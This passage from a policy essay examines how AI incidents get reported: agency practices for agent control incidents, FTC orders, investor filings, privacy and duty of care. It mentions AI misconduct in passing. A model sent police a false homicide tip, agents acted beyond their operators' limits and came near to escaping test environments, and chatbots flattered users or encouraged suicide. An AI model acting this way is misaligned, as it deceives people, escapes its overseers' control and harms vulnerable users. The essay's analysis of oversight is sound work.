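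The day after Michael got the job, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for dealing with incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The agencies ask companies to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system.

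These practices address a different problem from the one Adam Raine's parents faced. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. The visa applications appear to qualify. A chatbot that tells a user he is a prophet hasn't left its conversation or broken into anything, so the user could end up in hospital without a control incident occurring.

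The definition also excludes actions that happened mainly because an adversary directed them. That makes sense for engineers studying why an agent disobeyed, but chatbot injuries often happen in conversations that the user steered. The OECD's broader definition of an incident doesn't exclude misuse.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an older, voluntary agreement with a similar focus, under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, including biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It is unclear how much the companies use it.

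### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

No reporting law can make a company report an incident it hasn't detected. In another episode Anthropic disclosed, one of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report it.

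Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed the problem. If the law had required Anthropic to tell the police within 72 hours of finding out, the police might have heard a few days earlier, or two weeks at most, but they would still have had a false tip in their files for most of the summer.

In that case, earlier detection would have required better monitoring of the model. Legislators could also make outside complaints count as notice of harm to chatbot users, as the American crash rules do for crashes, but this works only when somebody outside the company recognizes the harm. Philadelphia's police had no reason to suspect that an AI had sent the tip. Similarly, a widow who has never seen her husband's chats would not know to complain to OpenAI.

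Companies could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, so a law could require them to check a sample of conversations and keep the results. That would add to the intrusion on users' privacy that worries Michael Geist, though checking a small sample with names removed would be much less intrusive than sending individual conversations to the police.

### Orders from the Federal Trade Commission

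A regulator with the right powers can order a company to hand over information. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. It used a power that lets it study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The orders came about a month after the Reuters stories on Meta and two weeks after the Raines sued. The FTC had received a few complaints about delusions months earlier, including the one from Utah, but the publicity probably influenced its priorities more. Companies send their answers to the agency, which can take years to publish a report. In an earlier study of social media and video streaming companies, the FTC sent its orders in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. At that pace, its findings on chatbots would appear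 in mid-2029.

The FTC can also investigate particular companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Merken and Scarcella explain that such practices could include hiding known dangers or making false claims about safeguards. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents. Such an investigation could uncover internal warnings that would otherwise emerge only through a lawsuit or a leak, but the FTC must first have a reason to suspect the company.

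### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American stock markets must tell investors about important risks to their business in public filings, and can be liable for misleading them. If chatbot harms cost a company enough, these filings might reveal them without any new law.

*Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, tested how well this works for AI in general. It covered 18,229 filings from 328 companies and 1,901 incidents for which a company had filed both before and after. In 950 of those cases, or 50%, the company hadn't mentioned the type of risk involved either before the incident or in its next filing.

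The share depends heavily on who bears the cost.

| Type of harm | Share missing from filings |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 98% |
| All 1,901 incidents | 50% |

The category most relevant to chatbot users, overreliance and unsafe use, falls between the first two. It is in a group of five risk types whose missing share fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% afterwards. But the researchers found that Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclosed little about the risks of overreliance on their chatbots.

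The improvement is smaller than it looks because the test was lenient. In November 2024, Google's Gemini told a student to die, and the researchers counted this incident as disclosed because Alphabet's filings had already mentioned the general type of risk. An investor who read those filings wouldn't have learned about the incident. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents.

Private companies such as OpenAI don't make these filings, yet OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, so investors will learn more about its risks, but only about those that could cost it serious money. A death that leads to a modest settlement might not matter to the shareholders of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

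### Candour, secrecy and privacy

People who want more reporting disagree about who should see the reports. Hoefer points out that a candid report would describe what failed, what the engineers knew and when. Another developer needs that information to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff also needs it to win a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers will want to say as little as possible.

The European Commission sensibly tries to reduce companies' fear of reporting by stating that a serious incident report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but a court could still use the facts in the report. Keeping reports out of court altogether would hide evidence from families. When someone has died, the better compromise is probably to protect the company's opinions about what went wrong but leave its logs and internal warnings open to discovery.

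California's legislators kept incident reports out of the public records because the reports could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response. That reason is convincing for reports about a stolen model or a recipe for a biological weapon. It is much less convincing for reports about a chatbot that encourages suicide, because they wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and parents could use them to decide whether their child should have the app. The state's yearly summary won't help parents decide, because it won't name companies.

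*Whose Risks Count?* cites research that found injuries in American mines fell after companies had to include their safety records in financial filings. Because the regulator already had those records, the finding suggests that publicity can change behaviour even when officials learn nothing new. The paper also found that Meta and Snap changed AI products after pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not because of their own disclosures.

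*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt and colleagues, favours giving different information to different recipients. Under this approach, if a death were linked to a chatbot, the regulator might get the full conversation, other developers a technical account of the failure, and the public the company's name, the product and the date the company learned of the death.

The full conversation is the hardest part of an incident report to handle. It may contain a dead teenager's thoughts about his family, or the name of a friend who never used the chatbot. SB 243 avoids this problem by barring all personal information from reports, but then nobody can check the company's account. Regulators should be able to see transcripts in serious cases, with tight limits on who reads them, because the Cruise case showed how much a company can leave out of a summary. Users also need to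 know the rules in advance, since some will stop confiding in a chatbot if they think officials might read what they wrote, and a few of them may have no person to confide in.

### Small companies and near misses

SB 53's drafters wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies with less advanced models. The computing power used to train a model is a reasonable guide to whether it could help someone build a weapon, but a poor guide to whether a chatbot could harm a lonely user. A start-up that builds a companion app on a licensed model hasn't trained a frontier model, so SB 53 doesn't apply to it, however many users it has.

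*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that incident reporting costs less than many other kinds of regulation, because a company pays only when an incident occurs and the paperwork can vary with its severity. This is a good argument for including small companies, though it leaves out the cost of monitoring. A developer with two employees could write a one-page report after a family told it about a death, but it might not be able to scan every conversation for warning signs. The law could leave that duty to larger firms.

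GovAI, an AI governance think tank, wants reporting rules to also cover near misses and to encourage companies to report early and candidly, according to Hoefer. The October practices include near misses, defined as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Agents rarely come close to getting out of their test environments, and engineers can study such a near miss in detail.

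Near misses in conversation are probably too common to report individually. By OpenAI's figures, about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT answered even 1% of them badly, that would be 12,000 cases a week, more than any office could investigate. A company could instead publish how often its safeguards failed in a random sample of conversations, and send the regulator a few of the worst examples.

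### Duty of care

A reporting law usually applies after something has gone wrong. Senators are also considering a duty of care, under which AI companies would have to show they took reasonable steps to prevent harm. Merken and Scarcella describe one proposal that would let the secretary of commerce ask companies for evidence of their precautions.

Such a duty could cover Meta's rules on romantic chatbot conversations with children, which no existing reporting law clearly covers. A regulator could act without first finding an injured child. The duty would also give OpenAI a reason to act on its staff's doubts before releasing a flattering model, since "reasonable steps" might include testing for sycophancy when a competitor already had a test.

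The word "reasonable" is vague, so companies would spend years in court finding out what it means, and small ones might copy a large company's safety documents without changing their product. Incident reports would help by showing a regulator which failures keep recurring, so that it could say which precautions it expects. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant AI incidents and recommend fixes, which would make those expectations more specific.

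The commerce secretary could ask a company for its chatbot rules without waiting for a leak, but would have to know what to ask for. If the secretary had asked Meta for evidence of its precautions, the company might have handed over a polished safety policy but not the 200-page guide its contractors actually used.
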